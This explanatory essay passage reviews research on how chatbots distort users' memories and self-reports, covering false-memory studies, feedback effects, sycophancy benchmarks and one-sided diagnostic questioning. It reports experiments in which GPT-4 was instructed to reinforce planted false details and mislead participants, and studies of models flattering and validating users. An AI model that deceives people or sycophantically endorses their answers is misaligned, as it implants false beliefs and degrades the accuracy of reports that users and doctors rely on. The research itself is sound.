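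Other researchers adapted the method, and their published rates of false memories in healthy young adults ranged from 0% to 65%, partly because some accepted a bare statement that the person remembered, while others required details beyond those in the story. Scoboria and colleagues therefore recoded 423 reports from eight studies using the same seven criteria, such as whether the person had added details, described images or rejected the story. They classified 30.4% as false memories and another 23% as accepting the event to some degree. The false memory rate was 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details and an exercise in imagining the event, but no photograph of it.

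In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment with 123 people in Ireland whose relatives were confident that they had never been lost in a shopping centre. In one invented story, a five-year-old runs ahead to the sweets aisle, can't find their mother and cries until an elderly lady helps. The researchers coded 15% of participants as having a full or partial memory of the invented event in the first survey, 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second.

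The interviewers got these memories largely with open questions, such as "Can you remember anything else about that event?" This question has nearly the same form as the cued invitation that forensic interviewers recommend, but the cue came from the researchers' story, not from the participant. One woman remembered nothing at one interview, but at the next she described running down the stairs into a clothes shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. A chatbot that has already suggested anxiety can get the same kind of elaboration with "Tell me more about the anxiety".

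The participants were more cautious than the coders. When asked directly, only 14% said they remembered the event, though another 52% believed it had happened. Even those the researchers coded as remembering it rated its clarity at an average of 3.2 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for true events.

Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, went back to the transcripts that Murphy and colleagues had coded as false memories and looked for six core details of the invented story. On average, people had explicitly recalled fewer than two. Of those with "full" false memories, 20% did not recall being lost at all, and neither did 58% of those with "partial" ones. About half had described something that could really have happened to them, such as getting lost in a different shop. After excluding the doubtful cases, Andrews and Brewin arrived at a rate of 4%, according to Szojka, Block and La Rooy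 (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*

*Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply to the recount, argues that people always reconstruct memories, so we should expect false memories to contain fragments of real experience. Szojka, Block and La Rooy point out that agreement between coders fell as low as 0.60 in Murphy's study and 0.49 in the recount. Researchers usually want about 0.8 on this scale, where 1 is perfect agreement.

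The 4% and the 35% mostly measure different things. Far fewer people form a clear memory of a wholly invented event than combine a suggestion with a vague image or a scene from another day. The looser measure matters more for self-reports, because someone who was once lost at a fair but now remembers it happening in a supermarket is still giving a false report. People may also change their account of themselves without any memory, as when a user tells a chatbot "I must have been anxious back then" based only on a belief.

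None of these rates can be used as an estimate for an ordinary chat. Participants thought the story came from a trusted relative. The story included a place, an emotion and an ending, and participants tried to recall it three times over several weeks. Plausibility also matters. In the study with a rate of 0%, siblings suggested a childhood enema. Szojka, Block and La Rooy argue that courts should not apply the results to allegations of child sexual abuse, partly because most children who haven't been abused have no ready idea of what abuse involves. Anxiety after a change of job is much easier to imagine, so a chatbot may be able to suggest it with less pressure.

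### A misleading chatbot and a misleading summary

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people remember a false detail better when it comes up in conversation. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiment. Each of 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK, and then did a short unrelated task. One group then did nothing more with the article, two groups read a summary of it by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and two groups discussed it with the same model. In one of the summary groups and one of the discussion groups, the model mixed false points in with the true ones. Finally, everyone said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article. Ten had, and the other five were false.

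People who talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people who received honest information. The misleading summary had a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase over the group with no summary or chat was small enough to be due to chance.

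This is evidence that people pick up false details more readily from a conversation than from a short text, but it doesn't show why. One possible reason is that people in a discussion reply and elaborate, and Scoboria and colleagues cite evidence that false memories are more frequent when people generate details themselves. The discussions may also have lasted longer or repeated the false points more often. With only 36 people in each group, the size of the difference is also uncertain.

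The experiment also differed from a chatbot asking about someone's life. The model stated falsehoods on the researchers' instructions rather than slipping them into questions by accident. The participants were recalling a text they had read minutes earlier, on a subject that had nothing to do with them. People can draw on much more when remembering their own week, including what they felt and what happened as a result, which should make some suggestions easier to reject. But they can't go back and check a past mood the way a reader can reread an article.

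### Who is most suggestible, and whether warnings help

Loftus tested university students, but according to the textbook chapter *Legal/Courtroom*, children and older adults can be more susceptible to misinformation than young adults. Chan and colleagues found more false memories among people who were less familiar with chatbots, but also among people who were more familiar with AI technology.

Interviewers often try to protect children with ground rules, such as "If you don't know, say so" and "If I make a mistake, correct me." In the staged-event study by Brown and colleagues, children at a higher developmental level who used these rules were better at resisting suggestive questions. But the children seldom used them, and those who did well when practising a rule were no more likely to apply it in the interview. In an earlier study that Brown and colleagues cite, practice led children to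 say "I don't know" more often but did not make their accounts more accurate.

General instructions to adults may not help much either. When Loftus asked her students how many demonstrators they had seen, she urged them to answer from memory, not inference, and the two groups still gave different numbers. This was a weak warning, though, because she didn't tell them that an earlier question had been misleading.

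A specific warning seems to work better. At the end of their study, Murphy and colleagues told participants that one of the four stories was fake and asked which. Of these participants, 85% picked the right one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The task was fairly easy because participants tended to remember the invented event least clearly. A notice under a chat window that the chatbot "can make mistakes" is much less helpful to a user because it doesn't identify the question that contained the mistake.

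Murphy's team could give a specific warning because they had invented the false story. A chatbot knows only what the user has told it about the past month, but it can check the transcript to see who first used the word "anxiety." If the chatbot did, it can say, "I was the one who brought up anxiety. Is that how you would describe it?"

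## Agreement, praise and paraphrase after an answer

Even after a neutral question, a chatbot can distort the user's report by how it replies to the answer. Suppose it asks the user who feels off, "When do you notice it most?", and the user writes, "Mornings, maybe. I sort of dread them." The chatbot responds, "That makes complete sense. Mornings are often the hardest time for people with anxiety." The chatbot is giving confirmatory feedback, which means telling someone that their answer was right, good or in line with other evidence. Here it has no way of knowing that the answer was right. Although the user has already answered, the feedback can affect how sure they become, what they write next and how they tell the story afterwards.

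### Praise for mistaken witnesses

In a 2001 experiment, Maria Zaragoza and colleagues showed people a film, then pressed them to answer questions about things that had never happened in it. The interviewer confirmed some of the invented answers and reacted neutrally to others. Chan and colleagues, who cite the experiment, report that confirmation increased both false memories of the invented events and people's confidence in them. Few chatbots would press a user that hard, but a user who doesn't know when a problem began may still name a month because the chatbot asked for one. The chatbot may then praise that guess as "really helpful."

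Feedback can also change how people remember their own certainty. In 1998, the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield asked witnesses to identify a culprit from a line-up that didn't include him, so every choice was wrong. Some witnesses then heard, "Good, you identified the suspect." They later remembered being more certain when they chose than witnesses who heard nothing did.

*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) used the same design to test whether the effect fades. The 253 students watched a one-minute video of a man dropping an object down an air shaft, learned that it was a bomb, and picked a face from six photographs of other men. The experimenter told some of them, straight away or two days later, that they had identified the actual suspect. On average, these students recalled being 64% to 76% certain,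 depending on the timing, compared with 37% to 44% for students who got no feedback. They also remembered having a better view of the man and paying more attention to his face, and were more willing to testify. Neither delaying the feedback nor delaying the questions made a significant difference, although the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

Of the students who had heard that they were right, 65% denied that this had affected their answer about certainty. Yet those who denied it recalled being much more certain than students who denied being influenced after hearing that they were wrong (6.7 out of 10 compared with 4.1). A chatbot therefore can't find out simply by asking users whether its agreement swayed them.

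According to Wells and colleagues, people form only a weak memory of how sure they felt or how well they could see, so when asked later, they infer it from what they now know. A witness who is told he picked the right man concludes that he must have had a good view. In an earlier experiment, witnesses spent three minutes thinking privately about their certainty and their view before the feedback, and this largely removed the effect. A chatbot could ask "How sure are you about that?" before reacting to an answer. Asking afterwards probably won't work, since slides in the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* report that attempts to undo the feedback fail.

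The effect is well established. *The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later* (2014) combined experiments with a total of 7,000 participants from the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia. According to the slides from the National Academies, confirmation raised witnesses' recalled certainty by 0.98 standard deviations, their recalled quality of view by 0.58 and their recalled attention by 0.48. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* extends the finding to 134 witnesses of real crimes in the United Kingdom. Before these witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect, their answers to several questions helped to distinguish those who had from those who had picked somebody else. This is a good reason to record a person's judgement before anyone comments on it.

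Someone who seemed to know the answer told these witnesses whether they were right. A chatbot's "That makes complete sense" is vaguer, and most users realise that the chatbot has no independent knowledge of how they feel in the mornings. But users may remember how certain they were about when they feel worst just as weakly as witnesses remember how certain they were about a face, and someone who later reads the answer will treat "I'm sure it's the mornings" differently from "Mornings, maybe."

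### A robbery, five false details and four ways of asking

Chan and colleagues, whose question about the robbers' car appeared in the previous section, ran the most direct test of feedback from a chatbot. They divided 200 people who had watched the robbery video into four groups of 50. After playing Pac-Man for a few minutes, three of the groups answered the same 25 yes/no questions, five of which contained false details, such as a robber's tattoo.

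One group answered the questions in an online form. A second answered them in a chat window, where a scripted chatbot asked the next question after each reply. A third talked to a chatbot that asked the same scripted questions but used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers told both chat groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. The control group had no interview.

Everyone then answered questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and 194 people did so again a week later. Five questions asked about the planted details, as in "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" Chan and colleagues counted any answer above the midpoint as a false memory. They also gave each group a confidence score between 0 and 3.

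| Group | False answers, same day | False answers, one week later | Confidence, same day | Confidence, one week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot with GPT-4 feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The percentages are shares of answers to the five items. People in the feedback group gave an average of 1.82 false answers out of five, or 36.4%. This figure doesn't show how many of them gave at least one false answer, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users.

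On the same day, people who used the chatbot with feedback gave significantly more false answers than those who used the form or the scripted chatbot. The form and the scripted chatbot did not differ reliably, so a chat window alone apparently added little. All three groups read the same misleading questions, so the difference between the two chatbots, 9.6 percentage points, is the best estimate of what the replies added. The rate of false answers with the scripted chatbot was already 16 points higher than in the control group, so in this experiment the questions had a larger effect than the replies, although the replies increased that effect by more than half.

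The results after a week are less clear. The number of false answers in the feedback group hardly changed, and Chan and colleagues suggest that memories induced by a chatbot may be more stable. But false answers rose in the other groups, significantly so in the control and form groups. The feedback group then differed reliably only from the control group. People in the control group had never had the misleading interview. They may have forgotten parts of the video, or the direct questions at the end of the first session may have made a car or a tattoo seem familiar. The remaining 8.4-point difference between the feedback group and the scripted chatbot group could be due to chance.

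The confidence scores are also hard to interpret, because a group's score could rise if more of its members had a false memory, even if none of them felt surer of it. The researchers calculated the scores by subtracting 4, the midpoint of the scale, from each false answer. Every false answer therefore scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 is possible only if people without any false answers counted as zeros. The feedback group's average of about 1 still suggests that many false memories were weak. Confidence in true memories was above 2 in every group.

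### What GPT-4 was doing in its replies

Chan and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to reinforce the planted details. If someone accepted the car, the chatbot replied that the answer was correct, repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car, speculated that the camera had recorded it, and praised the witness's attention to detail. This reply combines approval, repetition, new detail and an appeal to evidence, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. No group received neutral replies, such as "Thank you, I've noted that," so some of the difference might come from reading any reply at all, or from spending longer on each question.

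GPT-4 agreed with participants but was also instructed to challenge answers that went against the planted details, with phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". One participant wrote that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match the records, and that a tattoo might have been easy to miss. The participant later reported seeing one. A chatbot that only agreed with its users would have accepted the doubt, and might have helped this person keep an accurate memory.

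Agreement is harmful mainly when the answer was already wrong, which is more likely after a leading question. If a chatbot asks "How long have you been anxious?" and the user says "since March", agreeing makes the anxiety seem established when the question only assumed it. If the user had described their experience unprompted, the same agreement would mostly have made them surer of their own account, whether or not it was right.

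The other work from the same laboratory doesn't settle how an ordinary chatbot would affect memory. The MIT Media Lab presents the robbery experiment alongside two later ones, neither of which repeats it. One tested images and videos altered by AI. The other was the news article discussion experiment, in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues again told the misleading chatbot to deceive people. A more useful experiment would keep the robbery video and compare a chatbot with its usual settings, one that gives neutral replies and one that gives no replies. Until somebody runs it, the 36.4% is evidence only about chatbots designed to mislead, and the rate for one designed only to be pleasant could be much lower.

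### Opinions in acknowledgements

Chatbots do express agreement without such instructions. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023) used a chatbot to interview 399 employees of a large technology company about the values AI systems should follow. One version followed every answer with the same two requests, to elaborate and to give an example. Two others used a language model to write follow-up questions. In one conversation, the model wrote, "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias", before asking its next question.

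When a chatbot interviewing someone about values for AI responds to an answer with its own opinion, the respondent learns which view the interviewer approves of. Someone who was about to add that a little bias is sometimes unavoidable may then leave it out. Cuevas and colleagues found that such opinions often came up when the chatbot was acknowledging an answer. They weren't constant, since coders flagged only about 11% of the passages they examined, either for this kind of bias or for signs that participants were treating the interviewer as a bot. The study used an early model, but the 2025 model that interviewed students about AI in Zhang and colleagues' study also endorsed claims while praising the students, which suggests that newer models still do it.

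Acknowledgements tend to include opinions for a practical reason. A human interviewer can show they are listening with a nod or a small noise, but a text chatbot has only words, and designers often want those words to show that it has processed what the person wrote. "I see" could follow any answer, whereas "I completely agree" sounds attentive. If a developer asks for "active listening" without ruling out agreement, the chatbot may also agree with what people tell it.

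The same thing happens with experiences. If the user writes that the new manager ignores them, "That's so unfair of your manager" sounds sympathetic but also endorses one interpretation of events. The user may then find it awkward to add that the manager was on leave that week. "That sounds upsetting" avoids judging the manager but still names a feeling the user hasn't mentioned. The chatbot could instead ask, "What was that like for you?"

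### How a paraphrase replaces the person's words

A chatbot might respond to the user's earlier answer, "Mornings, maybe. I sort of dread them," with "So the new job has been giving you anxiety in the mornings." This apparent summary turns dread into anxiety, drops "maybe" and "sort of", and adds the job as a cause. Each change is small enough that the user might not correct it.

If the user replies "Yeah", they have in effect answered a leading question, and their reply appears to confirm something the chatbot wrote. The chatbot's next question may be "How bad does the anxiety get?" Language models generate each reply from the conversation so far, including their own messages, so a word a model introduces can easily recur. By the end, a summary for the user's doctor might read "reports work-related morning anxiety since changing jobs", although the user's own messages contain neither the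 word "anxiety" nor a claim about its cause.

The robbery experiment provides some indirect evidence that this kind of repetition matters. When participants agreed about the camera, GPT-4 praised them and restated the false detail about a car, so they read about it at least twice. Chan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which repeated exposure to a suggestion made people more likely to remember witnessing what it described. Changing the context between repetitions may make it harder to tell where the detail came from. A paraphrase followed by a question and a summary repeats a suggestion in three slightly different contexts. But nobody in the robbery experiment received a paraphrase without approval, so the effect of restatement alone remains a guess.

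A paraphrase can also leave things out. Cuevas and colleagues had one version of their chatbot summarise the interview and ask participants to confirm or dispute the summary. One participant complained that it "missed one of my most important points, even after prompting twice". This person knew what they had meant and was prepared to object, but a user who has struggled to describe a feeling has less to compare the summary with, and may accept the chatbot's fluent version as a better account of it.

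Still, a paraphrase can reveal a misunderstanding before it affects the rest of the conversation, such as when a user says "off" to mean bored and the chatbot takes it to mean nauseous. The safest way to check is to quote the user: "You wrote that you 'sort of dread' mornings. What would you add or change?" This keeps the hedge and invites a correction better than "Is that right?", which is easy to answer with a yes. If the chatbot must put the account into other terms, perhaps for a medical form, it can show the new wording beside the user's own words and label each, so that a doctor can see that "anxiety" came from the form.

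Even when a chatbot only quotes the user, it chooses which words to repeat. If it repeats "dread" rather than "maybe", it suggests that the dread is the important part. This is a much smaller intervention than supplying a diagnosis, and the user can see which word the chatbot chose.

### Measuring sycophancy about people's own lives

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user in ways that make its answers less accurate. It is fairly easy to measure on questions of fact. A researcher can tell a model that the capital of Australia is Sydney and see whether it agrees. When a user describes a quarrel or a bad month, researchers usually have no correct answer to check the response against, so they need another standard.

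In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 language models with human respondents and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Human responses are an imperfect standard, since strangers online may be too harsh. A related benchmark, *ELEPHANT* (2025), avoids part of this problem by presenting models with the same moral conflict from either side. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. Both parties to a quarrel can have a point, but if a model tells each of them that they did nothing wrong, its answers evidently depend on more than the facts.

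Cheng and colleagues also tested how such replies affect people, in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better and trusted it more. This is evidence that the chatbot changed how people judged their own conduct, which may or may not alter their memory of the quarrel. It suggests that a chatbot's approval can keep influencing people after the reply, and that users' ratings won't reveal the problem.

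*OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember earlier conversations, includes a test more closely related to memory. The test uses invented memories that contradict real observations about a user. Some are specific scenes with a date, a place and an emotion, while others are general statements about the user's life. The questions treat the false memory as something the user has already told the chatbot, with openings such as "Do you remember when I told you about...?" A sycophantic model accepts the false memory or adds details to it, which *OP-Bench* calls "memory-level sycophancy". A better model would point out that it has no record of that conversation.

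In this test, the false memory comes from the user's message, but in practice it might have begun with the chatbot. A chatbot might paraphrase a user's answer as "morning anxiety", store that phrase in its notes, and ask a month later whether the anxiety has improved. If the user has also started using the word, the notes and the user's reports will seem to confirm each other. Keeping the user's original wording and its date in the notes would at least allow the word to be traced to its source.

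None of these measurements shows how often a chatbot's agreement makes a self-report less accurate. Cheng and colleagues studied advice and judgements of conduct, and *OP-Bench* tests the model's behaviour, not its effect on anyone's memory. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that language models validate nearly everyone who posts about distress, but validating a feeling can be entirely appropriate. To measure the harm, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's replies and then ask people about events that someone else had recorded.

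### Support that doesn't depend on the answer

A designer might object that this caution would make the chatbot a cold interviewer, and that people tell a cold interviewer very little. Somebody describing a panic attack or an assault may need reassurance before they can go on. If the chatbot responds to each disclosure with "Noted", it may get a short, guarded report that is inaccurate because of what it leaves out.

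Some evidence suggests that building rapport helps. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) used language models to help interview children about a staged event. It concludes that the models' rapport-building strategies could increase children's engagement and recall, but advises against leaving the interviews to the models. An interviewer can build this kind of rapport by making the child comfortable, without approving any particular detail of what the child reports.

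Pleasant replies don't automatically bring better answers. In the survey by Cuevas and colleagues, people were more satisfied with the two chatbots that used a language model (average ratings of 6.7 and 7.1) than with the one that made fixed requests (5.2), but they wrote about the same number of words to all three. In a sample of the conversations, their answers to the language-model chatbots were no more likely to explain their reasons or describe their own experiences. The chatbots differed in their follow-up questions as well as their friendliness, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. It does show that designers can't judge the quality of a report by how satisfied people are. Some people also dislike artificial warmth, and one participant felt manipulated when the chatbot claimed to have enjoyed the conversation.

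The AI's warmth doesn't seem to have caused the false details in the robbery experiment either. Chan and colleagues found no significant relationship between how empathetic people found the AI and how many false answers they gave. This is only a correlational result from a small experiment, but it fits the idea that the problem is what the chatbot endorses.

The chatbot can therefore offer support that would suit any answer. A designer can test a reply by imagining that the user had given the opposite answer and checking whether the reply still fits. "Thank you for telling me" fits whether the user feels worse in the mornings or in the evenings, while "That makes complete sense, mornings are the hardest" fits only if the user said mornings. The table shows the results of this test for some replies to the user who dreads mornings.

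| Reply that endorses the answer | Reply that supports the person |
|---|---|
| "That makes complete sense." | "Thank you for telling me." |
| "Great insight. You know yourself well." | "Take your time. It's fine if you're not sure." |
| "Yes, that fits with what you said about work." | "You mentioned mornings. What are they like?" |
| "Anyone would be anxious in your position." | "We can stop or talk about something else whenever you like." |

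Consistency matters too. If the chatbot warmly thanks the user for describing dread but moves straight on when they mention a good weekend, the user may learn that it responds better to bad news. Praise for effort, such as "You're being really thoughtful", doesn't endorse any claim, but if it follows only answers about work, it will encourage more of them. Interviewers in Descriptive Experience Sampling, a method for studying momentary experience, avoid this problem by not praising answers at all. A chatbot that talks to distressed people probably can't be so strict, but it can spread its encouragement evenly.

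Sometimes a person needs more than even-handed encouragement. If a user says that a partner hit them and asks whether they deserved it, the chatbot should tell them that they didn't. That is a moral judgement about violence, and the chatbot can make it without confirming when the attack happened or what came before it. It can also tell someone who is having suicidal thoughts that it is glad they mentioned them, since encouraging people to disclose a danger is worth some risk of influencing the details they report.

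When a user asks, "Does that sound like anxiety to you?", refusing to answer would be evasive. The chatbot can first ask what the user's mornings are like, if it doesn't yet know, and then give its opinion and its reasons. It is then giving advice, which the user can weigh as an opinion. The record should show that the user described dread before the chatbot suggested anxiety, so that a doctor who reads "I think it's anxiety" in the user's next message knows where the word came from.

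## Questions that test only the chatbot's first guess

Even when a chatbot's replies are neutral, its choice of questions can distort a self-report. Suppose a user writes "I've been feeling off since I changed jobs" and the chatbot guesses burnout, which is exhaustion brought on by work. It asks whether the user feels tired, finds it hard to concentrate, dreads work and sleeps badly. The user says yes to all four. The chatbot then asks when the burnout began and recommends time off.

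All four answers may be true, but people with depression, an underactive thyroid or a new baby could give most of them too, and the chatbot asked about none of these. Its questions were hypothesis-confirming, meaning it chose them because a "yes" would fit its guess. Common symptoms make a "yes" likely, and acquiescence, the tendency to agree, makes it more likely. Each "yes" also shapes the chatbot's next question, so a guess based on one vague sentence can steer the whole interview.

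### Extraverts, introverts and a list of 26 questions

Human interviewers do something similar. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) asked 58 students to prepare to interview a stranger. Half were to find out whether the stranger was an extravert, and the other half whether they were an introvert. Each student picked 12 questions from a list of 26. Eleven of the 26 were questions people would normally ask a known extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Ten suited a known introvert, such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?", and five were neutral.

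Students testing for extraversion picked more of the extravert questions, and students testing for introversion picked more of the introvert ones. Having a reason to think the guess was right made no noticeable difference. In a later experiment, Snyder and Swann told 30 students that the stranger belonged to a sorority in which either 23 or only 7 of the 30 members were extraverts. The students understood the odds but planned much the same questions either way. Another 30 students competed for a $25 prize for the most informative set of questions. Only two of them planned equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and one of the two won the money on a coin toss.

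Snyder and Swann also had 40 pairs of students carry out the interviews. Twelve judges heard only the answers, and rated people whose interviewers were testing whether they were extraverts as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic. The hypotheses were assigned at random, so the questions probably caused the difference, although overall it was only just statistically significant.

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) reexamined those 40 interviews in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* and found that people had accepted the premises of the questions 97% of the time, whether or not they had the trait they were asked about. Most people can remember both a party they enjoyed and a time they felt left out. But one very introverted person rejected the premise of a question about livening up parties, replying that they had never been to one.

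Swann and colleagues then recorded women answering both sets of questions. Listeners who heard a woman's answers to the extravert questions rated her extraversion at an average of 5.47 out of 7, while those who heard answers to the introvert questions gave 3.49. Hearing the questions as well narrowed the gap only slightly (5.25 and 3.66). In a second experiment, some listeners learned that the interviewer had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. Those among them who heard both questions and answers still gave higher ratings for the extravert set (4.76) than for the introvert set (3.81). A doctor who reads a chatbot's full transcript may therefore still give too much weight to four answers about burnout.

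Such questions may mislead the person answering as well. In an unpublished study that Swann and colleagues cite, people who had answered ten introvert questions then described themselves as more introverted than those who had answered ten extravert questions. The effect disappeared within several days.

### When asking about the guess makes sense

The list of questions may have produced some of Snyder and Swann's result. Only five of the questions were neutral, so every student had to choose at least seven that suited one type or the other. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok offered people questions that differed in how well the answers would separate extraverts from introverts. People mostly preferred the questions that would separate them better, which suggests that people look for useful evidence when they can get it.

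Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is really a "positive test strategy", meaning that people look for something where they expect to find it. This is often sensible, particularly when what they are looking for is rare. If nearly everyone with a rare disease has a distinctive rash and hardly anyone else does, a doctor who suspects the disease should ask about the rash, because either answer would be strong evidence about whether the patient has it. The chatbot's burnout questions are much weaker tests, because many people without burnout would also say yes to them.

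### Four yeses and a question about weekends

Some invented numbers show how much weaker. Suppose 10% of people who write to the chatbot this way have burnout. Each of its four symptom questions gets a "yes" from 90% of people with burnout and 60% of those without. A fifth question, "Do you still enjoy your weekends?", gets a "yes" from 20% of people with burnout and 70% of those without. The table applies these rates to 10,000 users.

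| Users remaining | With burnout | Without burnout | Probability of burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before any questions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Those who say yes to all four symptom questions | 656 | 1,166 | 36% |
| Of those, the ones who still enjoy their weekends | 131 | 816 | 14% |
| Of those, the ones who don't | 525 | 350 | 60% |

The odds of burnout start at 1 to 9. Each "yes" to a symptom question multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so four multiply them by about 5. That raises the probability to 36%, so burnout is still less likely than not after four yeses out of four. A "yes" to the weekend question then multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7 and lowers the probability to 14%, close to the initial 10%. A "no" raises it from 36% to 60%, and increases the odds more than any two symptom yeses do together.

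Answers to the symptom questions could also have counted against burnout. A "no" to any one of them comes from 10% of people with burnout and 40% of those without, so it divides the odds of burnout by 4. A "no" is therefore more informative than a "yes". *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing* describes experiments in which people could recognise a diagnostic question but were not sensitive enough to how much more informative one answer might be than the other. Someone who correctly sees tiredness as a good thing to ask about may therefore read too much into a "yes".

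Trope and Bassok measured a question's diagnosticity by the average factor by which an answer would multiply or divide the odds. At the start of the conversation, this factor is about 2.4 for each symptom question and about 3.2 for the weekend question. The weekend question also has an advantage with users who tend to agree, because a careless "yes" to it counts against the guess and offsets some of the earlier careless yeses.

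Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that, among people with burnout and among people without it, the answer to one question gives no clue to the answers to the others. This is rarely true of real symptoms, since someone who sleeps badly for any reason is likely to be tired and unable to concentrate. If all four questions in effect picked up the same bad sleep, four yeses would be no more informative than one, and the probability of burnout would be about 14% before the weekend question. Even 36% is therefore probably too high for questions as similar as these.

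### Assumptions in abuse investigations

One-sided questioning is especially dangerous in investigations of suspected child sexual abuse, because the child's account is often the only evidence. *Associations between emotions and psychophysiological states and confirmation bias in question formulation* (Segal, Bakaitytė and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 60 psychology students each interviewed two computer-generated children about possible abuse. Software tracked the students' facial expressions, and sensors recorded their heart rate and the electrical resistance of their skin. Students tended to ask closed questions after showing anger, but not after showing disgust or sadness.

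Segal and colleagues take this as a sign that emotion can drive confirmation bias during an interview. The evidence is indirect, because an interviewer can ask a closed question without trying to confirm anything. Closed questions also tended to follow a lower heart rate, which doesn't suggest simple agitation.

They also cite a larger analysis, of 2,084 simulated interviews, that bears more directly on chatbots. Interviewers who began by assuming that abuse had happened asked more of the questions that experts advise against. They were more likely to conclude that it had happened, and more confident in that conclusion, but less likely to be right than other interviewers who had obtained the same number of relevant details. A developer who tells a chatbot that its users are probably burnt out gives it a similar assumption, although a language model might respond differently from these human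 interviewers.

### Answering before knowing enough

Language models often settle on an answer without asking any questions. In medicine, premature closure means committing to a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on 861 health questions from HealthBench, a set of conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Some questions gave enough detail for a direct answer, but others called for a follow-up question, a warning or an admission of uncertainty. The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice exam questions with the correct answer removed, so the only right response was to abstain.

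Each model ran once with an ordinary instruction and once with a safety rule added. For the health questions, the rule was to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty instead of speculating. For the exam questions, the rule was to abstain unless highly confident. The table shows how often each model settled on an answer too early.

| Model | Health questions | With safety rule | Exam questions with no correct answer | With safety rule |
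|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 16% | 64% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 19% | 81% | 65% |
| Grok 3 | 24% | 16% | 75% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 28% | 55% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% | 38% | 78% | 53% |

The safety rule reduced premature closure by only 4.2 to 7.9 percentage points on the health questions. The reduction was larger on the exam questions, but Grok 3, which improved most, also got fewer of the answerable questions right.

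The models closed prematurely far more often when a vague question sounded harmless than when it might be urgent, a difference the overall rates don't show. Under the ordinary instruction, they did so in 73% to 96% of the harmless-sounding cases, compared with 5% to 36% of the possibly urgent ones. A message like "I've been feeling off" would also fall in the harmless-sounding group. In one case from that group, a user described recurring hand tremors and gave no background, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice.

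A better instruction might achieve more. The ordinary one called for a "clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which hardly encourages a model to ask questions, and the safety rule didn't require any. The scoring was also automated, and the main judge, GPT-5.4, was itself the model with the lowest rate on the health questions, although the other judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well. Handler and colleagues finished their experiments in April 2026, so the rates may not apply to models released since.

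### Two ways to take a medical history

Some medical chatbots ask questions before they reach a conclusion, but their designers disagree about when a guess should start to guide the questions. DocCHA, a diagnostic chatbot, uses a guess early. In *DocCHA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) publish instructions for a language model to extract the symptoms mentioned so far, infer the most likely diagnosis, recall its typical symptoms and ask about those that haven't come up.

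DocCHA also scores each diagnosis by the share of its typical symptoms that the patient has reported. The score is |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|, where *S* is the set of symptoms the patient has reported and *T* is the set typical of the diagnosis. DocCHA uses the diagnosis with the highest score. If the four symptoms in the invented example were exactly the typical symptoms of burnout, four yeses would give burnout a perfect score of 1, but its probability would be only 36%. Every typical symptom the patient reports raises the score, however common that symptom is among people with other conditions.

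Liu and colleagues include some protection against this. DocCHA is meant to favour symptoms that differ between the candidate diagnoses, and it scores how fully the patient has described each symptom. In tests on 100 consultations about children, it reached the right diagnosis in about 96% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o, the language model it ran on, without the added structure. But the patients were simulated, answering from transcripts of real consultations and replying "I didn't notice that" when a transcript contained no answer. Such a patient never says yes just to be agreeable, so the test couldn't show whether DocCHA's questions would lead a real patient to do so.

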